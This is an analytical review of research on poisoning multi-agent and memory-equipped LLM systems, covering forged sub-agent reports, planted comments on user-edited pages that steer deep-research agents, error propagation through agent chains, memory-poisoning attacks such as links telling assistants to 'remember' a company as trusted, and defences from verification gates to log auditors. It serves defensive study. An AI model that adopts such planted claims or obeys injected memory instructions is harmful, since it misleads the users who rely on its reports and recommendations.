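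Even there, the system isn't always as bad as its weakest agent. Haiku alone accepted the stacked forgery in 136 trials, but the system failed in 75, so Opus must have rejected many of the false reports. Haiku's errors alone also didn't predict which facts the system would get wrong. Of the system's 75 errors, 57 were on facts that Haiku had got wrong alone, almost exactly the number expected by chance. Some of this mismatch is noise, since two runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time.

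Which agents are most vulnerable also depends on the attack. In a simulated test of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol followed a forged document in 100% of trials, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 5%. When a fellow agent asserted the false answer without a document, the same two strong models never accepted it, but Llama did in 13% of trials and GPT-3.5-turbo in 58%. The strong models seem to trust documents and ignore opinions, which is usually sensible but makes them vulnerable if they treat a sub-agent's report as a document. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted a false claim from a fellow agent, but adopted the same claim when it came from a sub-agent.

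How often real systems are exposed depends on which model does the reading. Wang and Mannby forced the orchestrators to delegate, and they describe the cheaper sub-agent as the default in both products, which is no longer accurate. Claude Code's product manager said that Haiku 4.5 powered Explore, the sub-agent that searches files (Willison, 2025), and Anthropic's documentation still listed Haiku in May 2026. By November, Anthropic had switched Explore to the main conversation's model in most cases.

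According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sub-agents inherit the main agent's model unless someone chooses another. Codex delegates when the user or the project's instructions call for it. Both companies still suggest cheaper models to save time or money, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-terra for scanning that is mostly reading, the job it had in this experiment.

### Research agents and pages that anyone can edit

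An attacker may need only a comment on a public forum to poison an agent that researches questions on the web, whereas forging a record in a company's files requires write access. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches and combine the results into a report.

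These systems search widely but often retrieve the same pages for different questions. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users create the content. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products. An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that keeps appearing for a topic, without knowing what any user will ask.

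Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 13 words to the search result for one such page, without changing the real web. In one case, they added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

| System | Altered text retrieved | Report cites the page | Report names the fake product or business | Named, if the text was retrieved |
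|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the false text, but those figures match the last column, which counts only runs that retrieved that text.

In Co-STORM, several agents discuss the question, and anything one of them cites enters a shared store of notes from which the system writes its report, so one citation is enough to carry false text forward. When Zhang and colleagues added a longer passage to the end of whole Reddit threads, the passage made up only 0.6% of the text that Co-STORM retrieved. The report still named the fake product in 52.5% of the runs where the passage appeared. OmniThink, which selects only the three most relevant chunks for each part of its report, named the product in 29.7%.

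The subject also mattered. After retrieving the short version, the systems recommended a fake roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, but an unknown cryptocurrency in at most 30%. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these results don't show how a strong orchestrator would respond.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised such attacks on their forum and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements with little evidence behind them. It retrieved the planted text for 99 questions, and 46 of its reports (10%) named a compound that doesn't exist.

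Blocking eight user-written sites keeps out the false text on them, but also the genuine advice. In Co-STORM, this cut the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2, while the quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues think the true loss is larger, because the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. Comparing a finished report with a clean one didn't expose the attack, because the two differed by only a little text.

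Zhang and colleagues counted citations in commercial systems but did not attack the systems, because an attack would have required publishing false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. This suggests that OpenAI's system is less exposed, although it may also read pages that it doesn't cite.

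## Where in a chain of agents can a false claim still be caught?

An orchestrator that reads a sub-agent's report is one step away from the source. In a longer chain, several agents may rewrite a claim before anyone acts on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder a claim becomes to check as it passes down the chain.

In the paper's chain, four agents produce financial reports. A researcher copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text. In the example given, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the reviewer, which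 has no access to the filings, approves the report.

Anyone with the filing could disprove the $71.2 billion by looking up one line. To disprove the 8.3%, they would also have to work out which two figures the analyst had used. A phrase such as "significant cost headwinds" contains no number to look up.

Singh and Pawar used a script to imitate the mistakes that language models make. It altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output, across 140 questions with known answers, moving dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points in a random direction. These errors were not attacks, since nobody chose the numbers to deceive a reader or get past a check, but no model had made them by itself either.

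A GPT-4o judge without the filings flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that had the correct figures flagged 91.9% in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the reviewer's. Part of this drop is probably harmless, because agents leave out some figures when they rewrite a text. In a later experiment without any checks, only 60.7% of the errors reached the final report.

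### Four states of a false figure

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a first-order Markov process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The states are the forms that an error takes. A program called a gate sits between each agent and the next, and compares the numbers in the text with reference values. The escape probability is the share of errors that the gate did not flag.

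| State | Form of the error | Step to the next state | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁, raw fact | A number that the researcher reports | The analyst calculates with it | 24.6% |
| S₂, derived | A change or ratio based on the number | The writer puts it into prose | 48.3% |
| S₃, narrative | A statement in the report | The reviewer approves it | 89.3% |
| S₄, invisible | An approved conclusion | None | – |

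The model multiplies the three probabilities to predict how many errors survive:

> 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

In the experiment, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the errors survived without gates, 58.4% with a single gate after the reviewer, and 16.2% with all three gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

The 58.4% is weak evidence for this. The gate at the end could flag errors, but no agent came after it to correct them, so flagging them couldn't have lowered survival. The difference of 2.3 points is probably variation between runs. A fairer test would let the last gate send the report back for correction.

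### What the escape probabilities count

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is measured on the errors that the earlier gates missed. The published figures imply that each was measured on all 346 errors. If the second gate had caught 51.7% of what the first one missed, and the third 10.7% of the rest, the three would have flagged about 89% of the errors, but they flagged 76.9%. The first gate flagged 261 errors, and the other two added only 5 of the remaining 85. All three gates made the same comparison, so they presumably missed the same errors, such as numbers in an unexpected unit.

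The 89.3% is also misleading because most of the errors were no longer in the text when it reached the third gate. The last column below corrects for this by assuming that a gate flags only errors still in the text.

| Boundary | Still in the text, no gates | Still in the text, with gates | Flagged | Escaped, as published | Escaped, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
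| Analyst to writer | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

Suppose 100 false figures enter the chain and its owner can add only one gate. If the gate is at the first boundary, it catches about 75, which leaves 21 in the text. The analyst and the writer would drop about a third of these anyway, so about 15 reach the reviewer. If the gate is at the last boundary instead, 66 false figures are still in the text when it runs. It catches 43% of them, and about 37 reach the reviewer.

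The early check is clearly better, but by less than the published probabilities suggest (25 escapes against 89). The late check might also do better on its own, because in the experiment it received only errors that earlier gates had missed or that agents had kept despite a correction.

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text afterwards. In 87 of the 266 cases that any gate flagged, the false number eventually disappeared but no agent replaced it with the right one. The resulting gaps lowered the reports' average score for internal consistency to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when the check came at the end. Singh and Pawar didn't run the chain with only the first gate, so their advice to invest there first is based on how many errors it flagged, not how many it removed.

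### When a later check is better

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, ranked the positions differently. They inserted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows and measured how much each fault degraded the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in middle steps did less harm, unless those steps combined many inputs. When the budget is limited, their system therefore gives priority to checking the last step, then the first.

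The disagreement comes mostly from where the errors start. Singh and Pawar put all of them at the beginning, where an early gate has the best chance of catching them, but only a final check can catch an error that arises in the last step. Ro and colleagues also used different tasks: reasoning, maths and coding problems, in which a later step can notice a mistake and repair it by thinking again. A writer can't work out Boeing's costs that way. A poisoned document or forecast resembles the Boeing case, so the place to check it is where it enters, though that check doesn't help if an attacker controls the last agent.

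In a system that isn't a simple chain, it also matters how many agents take input from a source. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false notice in systems with one orchestrator and several sub-agents. In LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when they gave the notice to the orchestrator and 9.7% when they gave it to a sub-agent. An owner who can check only one agent's inputs should check the orchestrator's.

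Xie and colleagues also showed that finding a false claim achieves little without a way to remove it. Their defence splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks the message and returns it to its sender if any claim is false. Without the blocking and return, only 3.1% of runs ended with a clean result, compared with 2.2% with no defence, even though the checking used nearly five times as many tokens. The gate after the reviewer has the same problem.

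A correction can even do harm if it arrives late. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models agents that adjust a belief over several rounds while a verifier pushes them back towards the truth. The verifier takes time, so it reacts to an old error. In the simplest case, with one agent and a delay of two rounds:

> next error = current error − strength × error two rounds ago

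If an agent's solar estimate has been 100 kWh too high for several rounds and the verifier corrects at full strength (1), the next errors are 0, −100, −200, −200, −100, 100 and 300 kWh, because the verifier keeps subtracting an error that is already gone. The swings die out if the strength is below about 0.62. In Itkin's experiments, numerical estimates from five of six language models varied more when the correction came later. A larger test with 400 factual questions was inconclusive, so late correction may be more of a danger for forecasts than for yes-or-no facts.

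### An attacker who writes for the checker

The main lesson of the snowball study, that rewriting a false claim removes the details needed to check it, also applies when an attacker planted the claim. The attacker benefits from this loss of detail without having to do anything to cause it.

These detection rates do not carry over to attacks that poison the source itself. The script changed the researcher's numbers but not the reference values, so the gates always had correct values to compare against. An attacker who poisons the source changes both, so the forged figure matches the source exactly, and a gate that flagged 75% of the random errors would flag none of these. A fabricated article can also introduce a claim such as "demand will be weak", which contains no number for a gate to check. The gates also allowed differences of up to 2%, and a smaller change may be enough to alter a close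 decision.

Random errors also disappear more easily than an attacker's would. About a third dropped out before the reviewer saw the text because nobody needed those figures, whereas an attacker would pick the figure that the report depends on.

Xie and colleagues tested how much the presentation of a false claim matters by inserting it plainly, as company policy, or as an urgent security fix. One defence was self-reflection, in which an agent reviews its own message before sending it. The table shows, for three agent frameworks, the share of runs in which the final result stayed free of the false claim.

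| Defence | Plain claim | As company policy | As a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 73–100% | 1–6% | 1–19% |
| Checking every claim (strict mode) | 93–100% | 85–100% | 77–100% |

In self-reflection, an agent judges whether a message sounds right, and the attacker had written the message to pass that test. Strict mode worked much better, but it checked claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves. It would be much less effective if the attacker could write to that knowledge base.

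Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents relying on the same wrong source may all repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. The grounded verifier has the same limit, since a claim quoted accurately from a forged record can still be false.

### Rules about what an agent may do

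Another approach is to restrict what the agents can do, since they may be fooled. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain in which a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects an action, and an executor carries it out on a store of emails. A supervisor passes the task along. They then replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and held the key for signing approvals.

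Without further protection, every unsafe action went through. Safin and colleagues then made the executor check the signature on the approval and a fixed list of which actions are permitted on which data. The validator still approved every unsafe action, but none went through. The signature check alone stopped nothing because the attacker had the key, so the whole improvement came from the list.

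The same researchers wrote the 60 test tasks and the list, and the two agreed on every task. The result therefore shows that a program can enforce a good list, which is unsurprising, but not how hard it is to write one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports this gap throughout the field, as its review found no enforcement study that examines what happens when the rules are wrong.

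Such rules can't stop a permitted action that rests on a false forecast. Suppose the warehouse's purchasing agent may order up to 300 kWh a night from three approved suppliers. An order for 5,000 kWh or from an unknown supplier fails the check, whatever the agent's reasons. But the false forecast of 600 kWh makes the agent order nothing, which the rules allow. Ordering nothing would be the right decision on a bright day, so a rule that checks only the action can't distinguish the two cases. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same problem in an operating system, where a file write that follows from sound reasoning looks exactly like one that follows from a poisoned memory.

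A rule that the battery must hold at least 100 kWh every morning can still limit the damage. The agent then buys 100 kWh overnight for $10 and is short by 100 kWh in the evening, which costs $40. The total is $50, compared with $80 without the rule and $20 under the best plan. On every day that really is bright, the agent spends $10 on power it doesn't need.

In some systems, the rule also depends on where the data came from. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), these systems label information from untrusted sources, track it through the agent's work, and restrict the actions it may influence. In the warehouse, such a rule could require the comparison with a second weather report before an agent uses an outside forecast to cancel an order. But an agent that plans from forecasts has to let outside data influence nearly everything it does, so a strict version of the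 rule would stop it from working. Another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), reports that existing methods of this kind also slow agents down substantially.

### Passing the source along with the claim

Both an early check and a rule about origins require agents to pass on a claim's source along with the claim. Agents that summarise in free text tend to drop the source, as well as any doubts and conditions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that restrictions can also weaken or disappear in a handoff, for instance when a summary turns an order to stop into a caveat.

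*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tests a way to limit the spread of claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Five small open models in a row each wrote a summary for the next one. They passed on either plain text or a form that listed the claim, its source, the evidence, a label for whether the evidence supports the claim, and the history of the claim's transmission.

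With plain text, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning after five steps by the same model, and only 31.3% did after five steps by different models. With the form, the figures were 96.9% and 95.7%. Some of this improvement may come from the form's separate field for the claim, which makes the claim easy to copy, but Cao and Dou didn't test the fields one by one.

The form preserves a false claim just as well as a true one. It helps only if an agent further down the chain reads the label "unsupported" and acts on it, which the experiment didn't measure. If an attacker supplies a forged source with the claim, the form would pass the forgery along intact. Cao and Dou don't report how much time or how many tokens the form requires.

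Uncertainty is harder to pass on than a source. Suppose the solar forecaster gives a 70% chance of about 600 kWh and a 30% chance of fog and only 250 kWh. If the next agent receives only "600 kWh, 70% confident", it has no information about the 250 kWh outcome. If it then reports "no need to buy power, 70% confident", the 70% is attached to a different claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) identifies this second problem, in which a value is passed on without its original meaning. Agents could pass on the full description, but *LProp* (2026) notes that every later agent then has more text to process.

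Xie and colleagues measured the overhead of tracking claims. Their system records where each claim came from and which other claims it depends on. It has three modes, which differ in how they handle a claim that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. Speed mode forwards the claim with a warning, balanced mode looks it up if it comes from an influential agent, and strict mode looks up every such claim. The averages below cover the runs that ended with a usable, clean result.

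| Mode | Usable and clean results | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as speed mode for five more successes in a hundred runs. For most purposes, the extra successes don't seem worth the extra tokens. Speed mode's warnings on unconfirmed claims and the blocking of claims that contradict the record already provided most of the benefit.

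Checks that need no language model are much faster and cheaper. The three gates in the snowball study together added about 0.9 seconds. Ro and colleagues found that a single check by language models can take up to 28.9 times as long as the unchecked step and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Their system avoids some of the delay by starting the next step while the check is still running, and goes back if the check fails.

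Cryptography is the lowest-overhead way to carry proof of a source. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes messages that come with signed records of what an agent did, such as fetching a page or getting a person's approval. A separate service writes the records, and the agent can't alter them. On Ghosh's own benchmark, the receiver accepted 10 of 712 false claims, compared with all 712 under A2A, a standard protocol for messages between agents. Verification took about a millisecond, and a typical message was between 2 and 12 kilobytes.

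These records would stop a compromised sub-agent from inventing a forecast and attributing it to the weather service, but they can't show that the service was right. All 10 false claims that got through cited a real result that no longer held, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code. A forecast from yesterday evening could mislead the warehouse in the same way if the weather service has since replaced it.

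## How well are poisoned inputs detected in working systems?

A signed record can prove that a temperature came from a particular sensor, but it can't rule out that someone was holding a heater next to it. Operators also need a way to judge the readings themselves while the system is running. TimeGuard can't do this because it works only during training, and the two anomaly detectors that Chen, Xie and colleagues tried on GridTroj did no better than chance.

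*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for live readings of electricity demand. A detector accepts or rejects each window of readings, and a repair step cleans the rejected ones so that the forecaster can still use them. Separately, a language model searches equipment logs for signs of an attack and reports to a human reviewer. All the tests used recorded or simulated data, so they don't show how well the defence would work on a running grid.

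### Six specialists and a coordinator

Each window contains 256 hourly readings, or almost eleven days. The detector has the forecaster predict the later part of the window from the earlier part, then compares this trial forecast with the actual readings. It tests the forecaster within the window because the readings after it don't exist yet.

Six small models, called specialists, each examine one kind of evidence.

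| Specialist | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Calendar | The hour, weekday, month and season of the forecast |
| Forecast | 31 statistics of the forecast, such as its average, range and number of peaks |
| Trial forecast | The same 31 statistics for the trial forecast |
| Regularity | 12 measures of how the trial forecast and the readings differ in distribution and randomness |
| Error | 16 measures of error and correlation between the trial forecast and the readings |
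| Forecaster's response | How suspicious the window looks before and after small changes to it |

The last specialist works in up to three steps. A layer added to the forecaster scores the window by estimating the probability that it is an attack. If the score is at least 0.5, the specialist smooths the readings and scores the window again. If the window still looks suspicious, the specialist separates the odd-numbered readings from the even-numbered ones and scores each half. A crafted disturbance may depend on the exact values of neighbouring readings, so a drop in the score after either change suggests that the change disrupted an attack.

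Every specialist passes a number between 0 and 1 to a coordinator, which also receives the number of steps the last specialist needed. The coordinator accepts or rejects the window. Reinforcement learning trains the coordinator and specialists together, penalizing missed attacks, false alarms and extra computing time. A heatwave raises demand sharply, as an attack might, but the hope is that a real change will look consistent across all six kinds of evidence.

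The detector adds each window it accepts to a record of trusted readings, which affects how it judges the next window. This helps it adjust to seasonal changes, but it may also help a patient attacker. If false readings rise slowly enough for the detector to accept each window, the trusted record will rise with them. Shi and colleagues list gradual shifts among the attacker's options but don't report testing one.

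### Scores on familiar attacks

The main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) with recall R (the share of attacks that the detector finds):

> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Shi and colleagues used two attack programs. DGA is a query-only attack, and GenIAS generates realistic-looking anomalies. They tried two forecasters, each with two ways of training the detector, and the best combination was the forecaster TimeLLM with the training algorithm GRPO.

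| Dataset and attack | Best combination | Other three combinations | TimeGPT's built-in detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regions, DGA | 0.992 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.154 |
| Romania, DGA | 0.991 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.316 |
| Individual customers, DGA | 0.920 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.231 |
| US regions, GenIAS | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.253 |
| Romania, GenIAS | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.162 |
| Individual customers, GenIAS | 0.984 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.315 |

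The best combination had an F1 above 0.91 on every test set. But half of the windows in each test set were attacks, so a detector that rejected every window would have an F1 of 0.67. The three scores of 0.78 to 0.79 on the Romanian data aren't far above that. TimeGPT's commercial detector scored well below 0.67, which mostly shows that a general anomaly detector misses these attacks.

Reinforcement learning contributed less than the specialists' evidence did. An ordinary neural network, trained on labelled examples to combine that evidence, reached an F1 of 0.951 and wrongly rejected 3.4% of genuine windows. The best reinforcement-learning version reached 0.965 and wrongly rejected 2.2%.

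The test windows came from later dates or different customers than the training windows, but the same two programs produced the attacks in both. Shi and colleagues don't report testing the detector on a kind of attack missing from its training data. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works, though not its exact settings, but they report no attack that uses this knowledge. TimeGuard gave less protection against an attack that its designers wrote to pass its tests, and the same might be true of this detector.

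### Repairing a rejected window

A system that discards suspicious readings leaves the planner without a forecast, and an attacker could cause that on purpose. Shi and colleagues therefore repair the readings instead. They use a wavelet transform to split the readings into a slow trend and four layers of faster fluctuations, then keep the trend and shrink the fluctuations.

The repair step searches up to 10,000 clean windows from the same customer's history for the closest match to the rejected window. It then shrinks each layer by the amount that brings the rejected window nearest to that match. The forecaster receives the repaired readings rather than the old window, because substituting the old window would hide a real change in demand. If no past window is similar enough, the system uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue. The match would be a poor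 guide if someone had already poisoned the customer's history.

The repair cut the error in the readings by between 35% and 83%. The measure is the squared error divided by the natural variation of the true readings:

> relative error = Σ (true − received)² / Σ (true − average of true)²

A flat line at the true average would have an error of exactly 1. In the best case, the repair reduced the error by 83%, from 11.54 to 1.92, but the error remained above 1 in all six combinations of dataset and attack. The forecasts recovered better in some cases. With TimeLLM on the US data, the error relative to the forecast from clean readings fell from 0.83 to 0.42 under DGA and from 10.42 to 1.14 under GenIAS.

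Repair can also make a forecast worse, especially when the detector has rejected a genuine window. On actual rejections, the full method made the forecast more than 1% worse in 2.1% of repairs, compared with 12.7% for a standard smoothing filter. On windows with rare events, the full method's rate rose to 9.7%, and only 55% of the rejected windows had a close enough match in the customer's history to be repaired. An attacker who wants to cause an expensive mistake may well choose an unusual day, when repair works worst.

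Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Shi and colleagues compare this with a 16-millisecond limit in IEEE 1646, a standard for messages in electrical substations. The limit also covers sending the message, which leaves 1.5 milliseconds for sending in the slowest case. The limit matters only when the check delays control messages, and an hourly demand forecast can be delayed longer.

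### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks on a real grid would be far rarer than in these test sets. Suppose a utility checks one window a day for each of 274 customers, or about 100,000 windows a year, and an attacker poisons 100 of them. The detector finds 91% of the poisoned windows and raises a false alarm on 5% of the genuine ones:

> real alarms: 100 × 0.91 = 91
>
> false alarms: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
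>
> share of alarms that are real: 91 / (91 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

The staff would have to investigate about 14 alarms a day and would find one real attack every four days. If half of the windows were poisoned, as in the test sets, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, and its F1 would be 0.93, compared with 0.035 in the invented year.

The best version in Shi and colleagues' comparison, with 96.2% recall and a 2.2% false-alarm rate, would do better. It would raise about 96 real alarms and 2,198 false ones, so 4% of its alarms would be real. A detector with 91% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real.

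Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. In Shi and colleagues' design, an alarm starts an automatic repair that nobody has to review. If 2.1% of the 2,198 unnecessary repairs each year made the forecast worse, that would be about 46 worse forecasts. The true figure could be higher, because the 2.1% comes from a mixture of attacked and genuine windows, and unnecessary repairs affect only genuine ones.

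### An auditor that reads the logs

In the third part of the defence, Claude Code audits the device logs of a virtual power plant, a business that pools many small generators and batteries and trades their electricity. It looks for connected events on different machines and writes a report that quotes the log entries behind each alert. A program discards any alert whose quoted time, device and log line don't match the log. Claude Code can recommend an action, but a person has to approve it.

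Shi and colleagues tested the auditor separately on 30 days of simulated power-grid activity from a benchmark called Sherlock (unrelated to Ro and colleagues' Sherlock system). The auditor detected 14 of 18 attack windows (78%) and raised five false alarms on 180 harmless ones. A set of fixed rules detected 11 attacks and raised eight false alarms. With so few attacks, the auditor's true detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to 91%.

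The prompt also gave it help that a real auditor might not get, listing the four types of attack in the benchmark and including solved examples from another simulated grid. Without the examples and the check on quotations, it found nine attacks. It found all seven cases of one type of attack that sends malicious commands to equipment, but only two of the four cases of falsified measurements, the type closest to a poisoned forecast.

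At five false alarms a month, a grid attacked once a year would get about 60 false alarms for each real attack. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how well human reviewers would tell the real attack from the false alarms. The check on quotations can't expose a forged record, and neither can a grounded verifier.

### Attacks that no single step reveals

An auditor that examines events together can find attacks that checking each one separately would miss. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is normal, but together they may leak the passwords.

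According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in commercial use still check one call at a time. One reason is that rereading the whole session at every step takes more computation. A typical Claude Code session grows to more than 100,000 tokens. If it grows by 1,000 tokens per step, a monitor that rereads everything at each of 100 steps processes about five million tokens. *AgentTrust* reduces this computation by storing earlier judgements and rechecking only what has changed.

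Memory lengthens the time between an attack and its effect. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. According to the researcher's account, which Stuff republished from The Conversation, the four kinds of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

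In some of the sequences, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack succeeded. An operator investigating an odd action could therefore close the case too early after seeing the agent return to normal. The account includes no detection rates, so it supports the claim that single-step checks can miss these attacks, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

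*MemPoison* found a related weakness in defences that screen records before the agent stores them. Some records look harmless when they arrive and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. For example, one note might say that the night desk handles a certain supplier's invoices, and another that the night desk's invoices need no second check. Neither note is suspicious alone, but together they exempt the supplier's invoices from the second check.

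Checking memories when the agent retrieves them would catch more of these, but the most suspicious-looking memory isn't always the harmful one. In an example from *DriftGuard* (2026), a flight-booking agent retrieves a strange-looking but harmless memory along with an ordinary-looking one that makes it send the payment to the attacker. A filter based on the text would remove the harmless one.

A more reliable test is to remove one memory at a time, run the task again and see whether the harmful action disappears. With ten retrieved memories, this takes ten extra runs, which is why *DriftGuard* looks for a way to estimate each memory's effect while the agent is working. The test can also miss a false note that is stored twice, because the remaining copy still has the same effect. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that agents often create such copies themselves.

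*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests how the risk grows as an agent accumulates memories over many independent tasks. It gives the agent the same test requests after different amounts of earlier work, so any change in behaviour must come from the memories. Its retrieval-time check found 97.0% and 98.4% of the risky cases in two evaluations with new triggers. These figures measure recall, and the base-rate example shows why an operator can't predict the number of alarms from recall alone.

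The order of an agent's tool calls can also reveal an attack. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that make an agent send information out by email. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the tool that recalls a stored fact and then the tool that sends an email. A rule based on this order alone had an AUC of 0.956, and a classifier using 19 features of the sequence reached 0.990.

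The rule works only if the agent retrieves memories through a tool call that the monitor can see. It wouldn't apply to Letta's core memory, which the agent sees before every task without calling a tool. An office assistant that looks up addresses in its memory before writing emails would presumably trigger the rule constantly. And if a false memory only makes the warehouse's purchasing agent favor one supplier, the agent still makes its usual calls in the usual order.

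### A risk score for each memory

The security company Forcepoint proposes scoring memories before an agent stores them. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* gives the example of a web page about travel delays with hidden text naming "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The agent stores this claim and, a month later, recommends the fake company to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

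Under the proposal, each memory carries a record of its source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score depends on five signals:

| Signal | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Source | An unknown web page counts as high risk and a company wiki as low risk |
| Wording meant to last, such as "from now on" | +30 |
| A contact, domain or vendor that the organisation hasn't seen before | +30 |
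| A contradiction with an existing memory | +40, and the system asks the user before storing it |
| A sensitive subject, such as payments or security contacts | +20 |

This is a vendor's design, and Faizan reports no detection or false-alarm rate. The only demonstration is a short program that blocks the invented travel page he wrote it for. He calls the program a proof of concept, not production code.

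The program's scoring rules are simpler than those in the table, and they show how such rules can miss false memories and block genuine ones. The program adds 25 points for each kind of suspicious wording and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory, and it blocks anything with 50 or more. The false claim about 15 Spotify playlists from Karunanidhi's test would get 25 points and pass. But "Official travel provider: Corporate Travel Portal", the genuine entry in Faizan's example, would get 50 points for the words "official" and "provider", so the program would block it even after the user had confirmed it.

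Contradiction is the most promising of the five signals because it doesn't depend on wording. The most effective defence in Zang and colleagues' tests also relied on contradiction, but 41% of attacks still succeeded. The signal also requires a true memory that the false one contradicts. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* makes a broader objection, that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how far an agent trusts a memory once it is stored.

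### Companies that write to assistants' memories

Evidence from working systems is easier to interpret if we separate exposure, demonstration and harm. A system is exposed if an attacker's material can reach it. A demonstration shows that the material would change what the system does. Proving harm requires showing that a real user received a worse answer or lost something because of the material.

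Microsoft (2026) has documented attempts to manipulate the memories of commercial assistants. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Some companies add a second request to the link, such as asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A visitor who clicks the button submits both. Over a 60-day period, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

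The attempts require little skill. Microsoft traced them to free tools, including a package called CiteMET. Promoters advertise these tools as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". The researchers looked only at links in email, so their count doesn't measure how many websites have such buttons.

Microsoft also demonstrated the method on an invented website, which then appeared in an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. The link could therefore write to memory, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants stored the request, or whether any recommendation changed. The report's account of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions is fictional. Microsoft says the effect differed between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot.

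Microsoft supplies a search that companies can run on their own email to find links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate for it. The search should work well on the prompts Microsoft found, since they all contained an instruction to remember something. It wouldn't detect a web page that just makes the false claim that a company is the market leader.

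### Two warm evenings at a Paris airport

Shi and colleagues cite as a warning the Industroyer malware, which caused a blackout in 2016. That power-grid attack sent malicious commands to equipment and didn't need to corrupt a forecast. A suspected case of tampering with a weather sensor in April 2026 more closely resembles the attacks on live readings, although none of the reports mentions an AI agent.

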